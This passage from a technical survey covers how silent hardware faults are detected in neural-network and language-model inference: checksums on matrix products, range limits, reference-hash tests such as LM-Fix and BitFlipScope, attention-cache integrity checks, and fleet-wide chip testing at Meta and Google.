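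Probes built for purposes other than detecting wrong answers have similar trouble. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that recognise high-stakes conversations. They scored 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, but their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different collection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long inputs and many-turn conversations.

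The husky in snow also has a real counterpart in language models. One method in the comparison by Hussain and Kantarcioglu has the model answer a question ten times and measures how much its activations vary, treating variation as a sign of error. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the method scored 0.27 because the model's activations varied less when it repeated widespread myths than when it answered correctly. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but an operator would have to know beforehand that the question concerned a myth.

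Hiding one cause of error from the probe during training is a fairer test of the claim that probes need no list of causes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a probe on four types of error, tests it on a fifth, and repeats this with each type held out in turn. In a separate control, it keeps all variants of a problem in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar question. A high score on new questions from the collection used for training doesn't rule out that the probe depends on having seen the same types of error or variants of the same questions.

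Many companies don't let outsiders read their models' hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gets around this by feeding the finished answer to a second model, the observer, and applying the probe to the observer's hidden states. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.894. Length alone is a weak sign of hallucination, but the AUROC was still 0.881 when only answers of similar length were compared. This weakens the argument from internal traces. If a different model's activations are enough to detect many wrong answers, much of the evidence must be in the text, and the model that wrote it need not have contained any inconsistency.

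The base rate matters here too. The probe's F1 score was 0.763 across all the models whose answers it checked, but only about 0.40 for the two that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers. At that F1 score, a detector that caught three quarters of the hallucinations would be right in only about 28% of its alarms.

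## Checksums and range limits on the network's arithmetic

Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The row and column sums of a product obey rules that hold for every input, so a chip can check the sums on a live request without having the correct answer. The check also needs no examples, unlike detectors that learn from examples what a sound network looks like, which can mistake an unusual input for damage.

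### Checking a matrix product

Suppose that each row of matrix A is one input to a layer, and that B holds the layer's weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]  AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The entry 50, for example, is 3·6 + 4·8. The columns of AB add up to 62 and 72. The same totals come from adding up the columns of A first, which gives [4, 6], and then multiplying by B:

[4, 6]B = [4·5 + 6·7, 4·6 + 6·8] = [62, 72]

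If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the chip raises an alarm. Huang and Abraham introduced this technique in 1984 and called it algorithm-based fault tolerance (Khosla, 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*). Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check adds only about 34 million.

The check misses damage that occurs before both calculations. If the 8 in B becomes a 9 in memory, the second column of the product adds up to 78, but the second entry of [4, 6]B is also 78 because it uses the same damaged weight.

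A checksum stored while B was still correct solves this problem. The stored numbers must not depend on the input, so the operator adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives the expected row sums of the product: 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93.

| Case | Row sums of AB | Prediction from the current B | Prediction from the stored sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 41, 93 | 41, 93 | 41, 93 |
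| 50 in AB becomes 58 | 41, 101 | 41, 93 | 41, 93 |
| 8 in B becomes 9 | 43, 97 | 43, 97 | 41, 93 |

Only the stored sums reveal the changed weight, and they need to be recomputed after every approved weight update. They do not reveal when a faulty compiler or request router misuses a correct product.

A second checksum can locate a wrong entry and allow it to be repaired. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes one that multiplies each entry in a row by its position before adding. With 58 in place of 50, the second row's plain sum is 8 too high, and its weighted sum, 1·43 + 2·58 = 159, is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 8 restores the 50. The method assumes at most one wrong entry per row. Errors of +8 and −8 in the same row, for example, would leave the plain sum unchanged.

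### Three test cycles in a systolic array

In a systolic array, inputs move across the rows of multipliers, and running totals move down the columns. *RunSAFER* (Vacca, Ajmone and Sterpone, Politecnico di Torino, 2023) uses the array's own units to compute checksums, to avoid the extra hardware that earlier methods needed.

When every test input is 1, each column returns the sum of its weights. The adders below the array, which normally combine partial results, also add up those weights as they load. The two sums should match.

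In an example from the paper, a column has the weights 2, −9 and 4. With every input set to 1, the sum is −3, which is 11111101 in eight bits. The test then sets every input to −1 and adds another −1 at the top of the column, so the result is 3 − 1 = 2, or 00000010, and every bit is the opposite of the first result's. If the wire for the third bit from the right is stuck at 1, the first result is still −3, because that bit should be 1 anyway, but the second is 6 instead of 2. If a flipped bit has changed the weight −9 to −25, the results are −19 and 18. Both are wrong, but their bits are still opposite, so the test can distinguish a changed weight from a stuck wire.

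The test needs a third set of inputs because 1 and −1 both end in a 1 bit, so the first two sets would miss an input wire whose last bit is stuck at 1. Each set takes one clock cycle, so the test adds three cycles to a matrix multiplication, however large the array is. A layer that the chip splits into 100 multiplications needs 300 extra cycles if the programmer tests them all.

In simulation, the test detected every stuck-at fault. Vacca and colleagues also built a 14-by-14 array on a reprogrammable chip and injected 20,000 faults, one at a time, into the bits that configure its circuits. These faults can disconnect wires or join them together, which the test was not designed for, but it still detected 94.6% of the faults on average while the array ran two digit-reading networks. For a 256-by-256 array, the extra hardware took up 0.31% of the area.

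Testing every multiplication does not ensure that every calculation is free of errors, although Vacca and colleagues say it does. The test missed 5.4% of faults. It can also miss a unit that fails for a single cycle during the real calculation, because the test inputs follow the real ones through the array and the unit may work again by the time the test inputs arrive. The reference sums come from the weights as they load, so a weight that changed in memory beforehand produces two matching sums, just as the 9 in B did.

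### Finding the faulty row

Every row receives the same input in this test, so a wrong column sum does not show which row is at fault. FLARE, the 2026 method that uses inputs without common factors, compares each column's result with a value stored in advance for that block of weights, so it can also detect weights that changed in memory before loading. If the deviation disappears after the chip reloads a sound copy, the fault was in the memory rather than the array.

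For example, with the inputs 7, 11 and 13, a deviation of 33 points to the row with input 11. A deviation of 77 could come from the row with input 7 or the row with input 11, so it takes a second pass with the inputs rearranged to tell which.

The error model of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues covers any error up to the largest number that the format can hold, M, provided that each column has at most one faulty weight register. M is 127 for 8-bit weights and 32,767 for 16-bit weights. A wrong row remains a candidate only if its input divides the error, so large inputs work best. The input 2 divides 63 of the possible error sizes from 1 to 127, while 113 divides only one. If L rows all have inputs above M/2, the chance that one pass leaves more than one candidate is at most

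(L − 1) / M

For 256 rows and 16-bit weights, this is 255/32,767, or about 0.8%. The method does much worse with 8-bit weights, which are common in accelerators. The limit is 5.5% for 8 rows, 11.8% for 16 and 53% for 31. There are only 31 primes up to 127, so in a larger array some rows must have inputs that share a factor. Arrays with 128 or 256 rows therefore need the second pass, which locates the row exactly under the same error model.

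Venkatasubramanian and colleagues simulated 500 random faults for each array size, and the results agreed closely with the formula. This confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real chips. The simulated errors came from the same range the formula assumes, and the language-model weights in the array did not affect the result, because the deviation depends only on the error and the input. Each pass takes one cycle, about 0.01% of the time a 256-by-256 array takes to process one block of weights. That figure excludes the division checks, which run on a separate controller.

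Their comparison with earlier work lists the Torino method as tested only on single stuck bits, although the 20,000 faults injected in its tests included other kinds of damage.

### How much rounding to allow

With whole numbers, any difference between the two sums indicates a fault. Many networks instead use floating-point numbers, which the chip has to round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a number between 16 and 32 must be a multiple of 1/8, so 20.05 becomes 20. The chip rounds at different points in the two calculations, so the sums differ slightly even when the chip has no fault.

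Engineers therefore raise an alarm only if the difference exceeds a tolerance. A tolerance that is too small causes false alarms on working chips, and one that is too large hides real errors. Gao and colleagues report that one earlier method set tolerances 160 to 4,200 times larger than the actual rounding error. If rounding shifts a sum by 0.01 and the tolerance is 1,000 times larger, a fault can change the sum by almost 10 without causing an alarm.

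The classical tolerance is proportional to K·u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the format's relative rounding step. Its derivation requires K·u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives K·u as about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers and about 32 with bfloat16, so the classical tolerance isn't usable for bfloat16.

Khosla measured the rounding differences instead. On one graphics processor, he multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices without injecting any faults, which produced about 80 million row comparisons. He then fitted a statistical curve to the largest differences and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million products. For these matrices, the tolerance is about 13 in a row sum, compared with a magnitude of about 21 for a typical entry of the product.

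This explains most of what the check caught and missed when Khosla flipped bits in the product. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so the check misses it if the entry is smaller than about 6.6. The check caught 155 of 200 sign flips. It caught 304 of 400 exponent flips, or 76%, below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. Some exponent flips shrink an entry almost to zero, which changes the sum by no more than the entry's size. The check caught none of the 600 flips in the lowest three bits, each of which changes an entry of 20 by at most 0.5.

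An early version of the program compared only the sum of the whole product, and it missed all 1,800 samples with sign or mantissa flips. Another version missed some of the worst damage because faults had made the difference infinite or undefined, so comparing it with the tolerance returned false. The corrected program raises an alarm whenever the difference is infinite or undefined.

Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by checking earlier. Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. A check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check on the stored result can. However, it requires changes to the program that performs the multiplication, and it can't detect a bit that flips afterward, while the chip writes the result to memory. Their complete method, which also adapts the tolerance to the mean and extremes of each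 matrix, raised no false alarms in their tests. It slowed multiplication on Ascend AI chips by 11.98% on average, far more than one would expect from the count of multiplications.

Checksums have performed less well on damaged hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Khosla, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried a checksum on 15 production machines known to be faulty, and it detected nothing on 14 of them. They used 32-bit numbers, for which the classical tolerance is valid, and concluded that the real errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. Tests with artificial bit flips, especially in the exponent, can therefore make a checksum look much more effective than it is on real faults.

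### Range limits learned from the first token

Errors small enough to pass as rounding may be harmless, since a network masks many small errors. A range limit relies on this masking and flags only activations of implausible size. Slides on *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) give an example in which a layer's activations normally lie between −2 and 6. A fault changes a 1 to a 9, and the program replaces the 9 with 0.

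The limits usually come from running the network on a large sample of its training data. For a language model, this can take up to 217.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and the data may not be available. Limits taken from other kinds of text cut off normal activations. With no fault present, they turned 1.09% to 1.81% of one model's correct answers into wrong ones.

FT2, a method by Sun and colleagues, instead sets its limits from each request. While the model produces the first token of its answer, FT2 records the smallest and largest activation in each protected layer. It then doubles these limits because one token is too small a sample. Without this widening, the protection caused more wrong answers than it prevented. For every later token, FT2 moves any activation outside the range to the nearest limit and replaces undefined values with 0. Setting large activations to 0 would do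 harm, because language models sometimes produce very large values when nothing is wrong.

FT2 protects only layers whose output reaches the next weighted sum without passing through a scaling step or an activation function. Those operations tend to shrink extreme values, so errors in the other layers do less harm. Its range limits take up at most 512 bytes per model.

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion weights on question answering and school mathematics. They flipped one bit, two bits or one exponent bit in each run, and counted the result as silent data corruption only if the final answer was wrong. FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average, to 0.25% of runs. It added 3.42% to the running time, and 8.91% in the worst case.

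The remaining errors include wrong values within the limits. Doubling the range in the slides' example gives −4 to 12, so the 9 would now pass, as would a 3 that a flipped sign bit changes to −3. A checksum on whole numbers would catch both. If a flipped exponent bit changes 0.5 to 32,768, FT2 reduces it to the limit of 12, which is much less harmful but still wrong. The model continues with its answer after these corrections, so an operator who wants to know that the hardware is failing would have to count them.

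The published reduction applies to brief arithmetic faults, with at most one per answer. Sun and colleagues assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory, and they don't test permanent damage. A broken multiplier could distort the first token's activations too, and FT2 would then treat the distorted range as normal.

Sun and colleagues consider faults during the first token unimportant because that step took less than 9% of the running time and the faults seldom led to a wrong answer once undefined values had been replaced. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), however, finds this stage of language-model inference particularly vulnerable and proposes generating the first token twice to compare the results. The second run reuses the stored context and processes only the last input token again, so the first token arrives 3.37% later. This method detected 82.20% of the faults in the experiment,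 but an error in the stored context can affect both runs in the same way.

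## Comparing a language model's internal values with a stored record

Generating a token twice reveals only brief faults. To detect permanent damage, the operator needs a record from before the damage occurred. A directed internal-state test compares a running network with such a record. Its designer must choose which part of the network to examine, what input will exercise that part, and what values to expect there. For example, the tester could feed a language model a fixed passage of 200 tokens and compare the activations leaving its last layer with those the approved model produced for the same passage. Examining internal values reveals errors that masking would hide at the output.

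For decades, chip engineers have tested circuits by comparing internal values with the correct ones. A chip keeps intermediate results in registers, which are small memory cells between blocks of logic. The chip's pins don't give direct access to these registers, so for scan testing the designer adds wiring that can link them into a long chain. The tester shifts a chosen pattern of bits into the chain, runs the chip for one clock cycle, then shifts the results out and compares them with the correct ones. This makes the logic between registers easier to test, because the tester can set its inputs and read its outputs.

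Software can easily read a language model's activations because they are ordinary numbers in memory, but it is harder to know what they should be. A chip designer can calculate the correct response from the circuit's truth tables. A language model has no truth tables, so the tester records the approved model's response instead. The test is therefore an integrity check. A match shows that the computation for that input hasn't changed since the recording, but not that the model behaves well.

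### LM-Fix

LM-Fix, a program published in November 2025, applies this kind of test to language models with 1 to 30 billion weights. According to *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), LM-Fix runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the final layer's activations with a stored reference.

The undamaged model first processes the test input and generates a single token. LM-Fix stores a hash of the last transformer layer's output tensor (an array of numbers). The hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the tensor does. While the model is in use, LM-Fix runs the same input again and compares the new hash with the stored one. Storing a hash takes less memory than storing the tensor. If a model's hidden state has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the state for one token takes up 8 kilobytes, while a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes. LM-Fix needs less than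 a kilobyte for detection on every model tested.

The designers ran 500,000 trials per model, flipping one random bit in the model's weights each time, and recorded how often the test detected the change. The table shows the detection rate at different test input lengths for six of the ten combinations of model and number format.

| Model and number format | 1 token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Added running time, 200 tokens |
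|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating-point | 8.1% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, 16-bit floating-point | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% |
| QwQ 30B, 8-bit floating-point | 9.6% | 72.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 2.8% |

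The designers recommend 200 tokens and report a detection rate of over 94% at that length. The average over all ten combinations is 94.7%, but five of the ten fall below that average. Running the test with every user request adds between 1.0% and 7.7% to the running time, and running it every few minutes would add much less.

Longer inputs work better because the damaged weight multiplies a different activation for each additional token, so it has more chances to cause a change that survives rounding in later steps.

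Several flipped bits are easier to detect than one, and LM-Fix detected nearly all cases with more than one flip. On Llama 2 13B, it misses a single flip 8.9% of the time, so it would miss both of two independent flips only 0.8% of the time.

Most of the flips that went undetected were in the least significant bits. The designers call them "silent safe bit-flips" because they made no meaningful difference to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Ignoring them seems reasonable, though perplexity is averaged over a whole text and could hide a change that matters only for a few unusual inputs.

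The test can also miss damage to a weight because of where the weight is in the model. A language model begins by looking up a row of numbers for each input token, in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. A test of 200 tokens uses at most 200 of these rows, so it can't detect damage to the others through this lookup. Weights used only after the last transformer layer, to turn its activations into scores for the next token, don't affect the recorded tensor. Both parts need a separate checksum. Karamat and colleagues argue more broadly that a single fixed input may leave some units and weights inactive, and that an attacker could exploit its predictability.

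### Repairing the damage

If the hashes differ, LM-Fix clears the system's cache, which holds temporary copies of recently used data, and repeats the test. If the hashes now match, only the temporary copy was damaged. Otherwise, LM-Fix compares intermediate activations to find the faulty layer, searches that layer for the damaged rows and columns of weights, and calculates the original weights from redundant data stored in advance.

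The calculation solves a set of equations. Suppose a unit multiplies its inputs, 2 and 4, by the weights 3 and w, where w is damaged. If the sum should be 26 according to the stored data, then 6 + 4w = 26, so w must be 5. In the designers' tests, this kind of repair was over 100 times faster than reloading the model, but it needs far more memory than detection. Karamat and colleagues put the extra memory at up to 5%, or about 0.8 gigabytes for a model with eight billion 16-bit weights. They also object that LM-Fix assumes linear equations even for layers that aren't linear.

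### When exact comparison works

Comparing hashes works only if the undamaged model produces exactly the same numbers every time. It may not, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 1/8 apart, so 16 + 0.05 rounds to 16, and adding another 0.05 gives 16 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.1, and 16 + 0.1 rounds to 16.125.

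A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. Services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the sum is split and therefore the order of addition. According to *CoRun* (2026), standard programs choose the split by batch size because a split that suits a large batch would leave much of the processor idle when there is only one request. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from attention code, where the batch size determines the number of parts, even when the request is the same. It distinguishes this from variation between runs of the same batch, which has other causes and is uncommon in current language-model inference.

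Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests the processor is handling at the time can also affect which weights are used.

A model's internal values also depend on the hardware and software used to run it. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) considers two implementations that each reproduce their own results exactly, but whose results differ from each other. A hash recorded on one type of processor may therefore not match on another, and a software update can make the hash obsolete even if the weights stay the same.

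Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured these differences on three models with four to eight billion weights. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt by about 1%. In another 16-bit format, which keeps three more binary digits, the change was about one-eighth as large. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all of these hidden states were identical to the last bit for two of the models. The differences changed only 0.076% of probe verdicts at the prompt, but even the smallest change to a hidden state would change its hash.

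The differences grow as the model generates text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the prompts, and by the twentieth token, a quarter of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Once two runs differ in a token, a tester would be comparing internal values for two different texts. This is a good reason for LM-Fix to generate only one token.

One solution is to use programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. *DiFR* points out that if the model, software and device are also fixed, a tester can run the model once and check for equality. Fixing the order makes the service slower. In *CoRun*'s measurements, it added about 14 milliseconds to the attention step and 9 to 19 milliseconds to each of four groups of matrix multiplications. *LLM-42* (2026) also finds a substantial loss of speed and suggests that this may be why such programs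 are largely confined to debugging and verification.

To avoid slowing down users' requests, the operator can leave them as they are and run the periodic test input alone, always on the same type of processor with the same software. But this test may run different code from the code that serves users. For instance, a test that always runs in a batch of one would miss a bug that affects only batches of 32 requests. LM-Fix can also run its test alongside users' requests, which is closer to normal service, but then a change in batch size may look like damage unless the additions always happen in the same order.

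### Finding the damaged block

BitFlipScope, a December 2025 program by Karamat and colleagues, is designed to find which part of a damaged model is faulty. It uses a tolerance to allow for small differences, and it has one procedure for operators who still have an undamaged copy and another for those who don't.

With an undamaged copy, BitFlipScope runs the same inputs through both models and compares their hidden states after each transformer block. It measures the difference as

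d = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_faulty)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers are in exact proportion. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so d is 0.04. To set the tolerance, Karamat and colleagues compare undamaged models with each other and take the value that 99.9% of the differences stay below. The first block to exceed it is the first suspect, and further sharp rises in d point to others.

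BitFlipScope then compares the parts of the suspect block, computes hashes of the weight tensors in the most affected part, and searches the tensors whose hashes don't match. In one example, a flipped bit in block 9 of Llama 3.2 3B lowered the cosine similarity to 0.85 for the block and 0.55 for the damaged part. The program found every fault in tests on four blocks in each of two models. For a model with 16 blocks, Karamat and colleagues count 16.8 million comparisons, compared with 1.88 billion for searching all the weights. The count leaves out running both models and computing the hashes.

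The tolerance suits a search for damage that another test has already detected, but it would be less suitable for an alarm. If each of 32 blocks independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit by accident, about 3% of tests on an undamaged model would fail. Testing every five minutes would cause about nine false alarms a day. As with checksums, a comparison that uses a tolerance also misses very small errors that an exact hash could detect.

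Without an undamaged copy, BitFlipScope uses the way a transformer block adds its result to its input. It multiplies the block's contribution, F, by a factor α:

h_next = h + α · F(h)

BitFlipScope changes α from its normal value of 1 to eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measures how much the model's loss changes. The loss is a measure of the model's errors on questions with known answers. Strengthening a damaged block usually increases the loss a lot, while weakening it reduces the loss. Changing α for an undamaged block has a smaller effect. BitFlipScope adds up the sizes of the eight changes for each block and looks for a total far from the median. If most totals lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and one block's total is 5.0, it flags that block as possibly damaged.

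This procedure needs test questions with correct answers, but no record of the model's internal values. It also assumes that most blocks are undamaged. For a model with 32 blocks, using eight values per block requires 256 runs through the set of questions, although Karamat and colleagues suggest that two values per block, or 64 runs, would be enough.

Once BitFlipScope has found the damaged block, it can set the block's contribution to zero. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, from 61% to 3.2%, and zeroing the block's contribution raised it to 51%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. Replacing the damaged weights with those from an undamaged copy restored the original accuracy in every case.

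These were catastrophic faults. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores 3.2% has probably stopped giving usable answers. Because Karamat and colleagues deliberately chose bits with a large effect, their results provide little evidence about whether the procedure without a copy could find a fault that lowers accuracy by two points. The repaired model also differs from the approved one, so an exact test would keep failing until the operator restored the weights or approved the repair with a new reference.

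### Damage in the attention cache

Many operators compute a hash of the weight file before they load a model. This confirms that the stored weights are the approved ones, but it can't detect a bit that flips after the weights reach the processor's memory, or a multiplier that returns wrong products. A directed internal-state test can detect both kinds of fault if they affect the values computed from the test input, although the LM-Fix figures above cover only faults in weights.

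File hashes and tests of the weights don't detect damage to the attention cache. For each token it processes, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens to find relevant information in the text so far. It caches them to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache's contents differ between conversations, so nobody can record the correct contents in advance. A test input creates its own entries, so the test can pass while a user's entry is damaged.

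Many users can share the same stored keys and values. A service often puts the same instructions at the start of every request, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores the keys and values for this text once, in blocks of usually 16 tokens. It identifies each block by a hash of the tokens, not of the keys and values, so the hash still matches when the keys and values are damaged.

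Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in the values of such blocks. They ran 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and tested each of the 16 bit positions in a bfloat16 number. For 13 of the positions, fewer than 1% of trials produced incoherent or repetitive text. The other three were the highest exponent bits, and flipping the highest one produced such text in 127 of 150 trials.

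Even when the text stayed coherent, it often differed from the original. Flipping the lowest bit changed an average of 20% of the answers that used the damaged block, and flipping a bit in most other positions changed between 30% and 60%. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of example atoms. The new answer is just as good as the original, so an operator who saw only that answer would have no reason to suspect a fault. The percentages therefore count changed answers, not wrong ones.

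The damage affected only requests that started with the shared text. In a separate experiment with 120 trials, requests with a different beginning received exactly the same answers as before. Among requests that used the damaged block, the share of changed answers did not decline significantly over 100 consecutive requests, because vLLM kept reusing the block. Averaging a quality score over the whole service could therefore hide a fault that persistently affects one customer.

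Yamamoto and Matsuura inserted the faults with software and assumed that any bit could flip. Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit, but they note that many graphics processors come with it switched off. The maintainers of vLLM declined a proposed patch because they considered a deliberate attack of this kind implausible, but an ordinary memory error could cause the same damage.

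The patch computes a hash of the keys and values when a shared block is complete, then checks it each time a new request reuses the block. If the hash has changed, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected faults and raised no false alarms in 3,000 undamaged requests. Rounding differences don't affect it because it compares stored bits rather than recalculating the keys and values.

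The check didn't slow the service, but the experiment handled one request at a time on a machine whose main and graphics processors share memory. On most servers, the check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block from the graphics processor. Shared instructions of 8,000 tokens fill 500 blocks, so the check would copy more than a gigabyte per request. The check also misses a bit that flips after the comparison but before the model reads the block, and it doesn't protect the part of the cache that grows during a user's conversation.

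### Checks inside the stored numbers

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) closes these gaps with an accelerator design that checks weights, activations and the attention cache as the chip reads them from memory. It embeds most check bits in the data itself, because a separate check value for every small piece of data would take up space and also have to be read.

The scheme divides 4-bit weights into units of 512. For each unit, a secret key and the preceding data determine a 36-bit check value, and a fixed calculation on the lowest bits of the 512 weights must produce that value. A one-bit version would require the lowest bits to have an odd sum. If three weights had lowest bits of 1, 0 and 1, the sum would be 2, so the designers would flip whichever bit does the least harm to the model. In the full version, they can adjust 512 bits to match a 36-bit value, so they have many solutions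 to choose from.

Hiding a check in the data changes the data it is meant to protect. SILK solves this by including each unit's lowest bits in the calculation for the next unit. It makes these changes while converting the model to 4-bit weights, so it can adjust later weights to compensate. On the 4-bit models tested, the checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average.

Activations and cache entries don't exist until the model runs, so nobody can optimise them in advance. SILK therefore stores their check bits in spare codes. An 8-bit integer can represent numbers from −128 to 127, but some formats use only −127 to 127. SILK treats −128 as a second way to write zero, so each zero can carry one check bit without changing its value. If a unit has too few zeros, SILK stores the remaining check bits in the lowest bits of other numbers.

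That happened for 85.4% of the check bits in 8-bit caches, each of which can change a number by at most one step. On school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, within the margin of error.

During inference, the chip holds each unit until its check passes. It usually holds a weight unit until the next unit has passed too. It releases a result only after all the data used to produce it has passed a fuller check. A random change has about a 1 in 69 billion chance of passing a single 36-bit check.

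In circuit simulations with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, SILK added 0.41% to the time for processing the model's weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design with separate check values. The checking hardware took up 25% of the simulated accelerator, and an operator can't add it to an existing graphics processor with a software update.

SILK assumes that the chip's own arithmetic and memory are sound. A broken multiplier can turn correct weights and a correct cache entry into a wrong activation. SILK will then add a valid check to that activation when the chip writes it to memory, and the check will pass when the chip reads it back. Finding the broken multiplier requires testing the calculation itself, such as with a checksum on the matrix product or a test input with a recorded response.

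## Updating hardware tests after chips are in service

Data-centre operators keep testing chips in service because a multiplier can have a defect that every factory test misses, or can break after months of use. They have to change the tests as new defects turn up.

Meta learned of defects in its processors through lost data. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, describe a calculation of 1.1⁵³ that returned 0 instead of 156.24, which made rows disappear from a database. An earlier Meta report, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), proposed testing machines in service by running calculations with known results, either during maintenance or on a timer, for example every 15 days. Google also reported processor cores with similar defects in 2021.

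Testing a chip once is not enough, because these defects cause errors only some of the time. A faulty processor may compute 3 × 5 correctly but give 10 for 3 × 4, or give the right answer at one voltage or temperature and a wrong one at another. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculations on one device every day, and it failed only after six months.

### How many defective chips reach service

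Google has published the most detailed count of chips with manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 5,000 such chips per million, while the industry expects 100 to 500. They base this estimate on chips that manufacturers replaced, excluding those replaced for other reasons, such as design bugs. Most of the replaced chips were never fully diagnosed.

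About 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. Google ran long tests on some of the replaced chips and counted those that gave wrong results. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of server, and newer generations were not clearly better. These rates are lower bounds because the tests can miss defective chips.

There is less evidence on how many AI accelerators are defective. Mitra and colleagues say the problem affects every type of chip but give no separate count for accelerators. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and links this to accelerators' denser circuits. However, Dixit and colleagues had already given the same rate for silicon devices in general, and Meta does not explain how it counted faults in accelerators.

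The table shows how often defective chips make mistakes, with two results from Google and one from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a July 2026 paper on AEGIS, a program that looks for silent data corruption during language model training.

| Chips | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Processors known to corrupt data | One wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking (median) | Many test programs on two types of server |
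| AI accelerators known to be defective | One wrong output per 1,090 hours of checking (median) | Checks on 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs |
| Graphics processors in ordinary service | 18 incidents in 35 million hours, from 13 faulty processors | AEGIS, during language-model training |

The first two rates apply only to chips already known to be defective. An hour of general testing would catch the median defective processor less than once in 1,000 attempts, probably because most of the test programs never perform the calculation that goes wrong. A short test that performs that calculation can therefore be more useful than a long general test.

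At the AEGIS rate, a training job on 10,000 graphics processors would have an incident about every eight days. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites similar rates elsewhere, with one disruption every one to two weeks for Google's Gemini models and six in a 54-day training run at Meta. These figures count only detected incidents, on clusters of different sizes, so they don't give a defect rate per chip.

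*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million hours of simulation to study how faults in a graphics processor's logic gates produce wrong values. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traced simulated permanent faults through language-model training, one fault at a time. Operators cannot use either study to determine how many chips in a building have such faults.

Some chips develop defects as they age. Of the defective chips that Google sent back to manufacturers for analysis, 29% failed factory tests they had once passed. Google sends back fewer than 10% of its defective chips and picks the interesting ones, so the share among all its defective chips may differ. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also notes that healthy accelerators can begin to corrupt data during a long training job.

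### Meta's long and short tests

Meta's long tests, called Fleetscanner, run on machines that are already out of service for a firmware upgrade, a new operating system or a repair. Fleetscanner runs calculations with known results and quarantines any machine that gets one wrong. The short tests, called Ripple, run alongside users' work. The totals published by Dixit and colleagues work out to an average of about a minute per Fleetscanner test and about 40 milliseconds per Ripple test.

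| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Total testing time | 4 billion seconds in about three years | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of detected defects that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this scheme found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About six months | About 15 days |

The percentages cover one family of processor defects. They add up to 100% because the total includes only defects that at least one scheme detected, so they don't measure how many defects both schemes missed.

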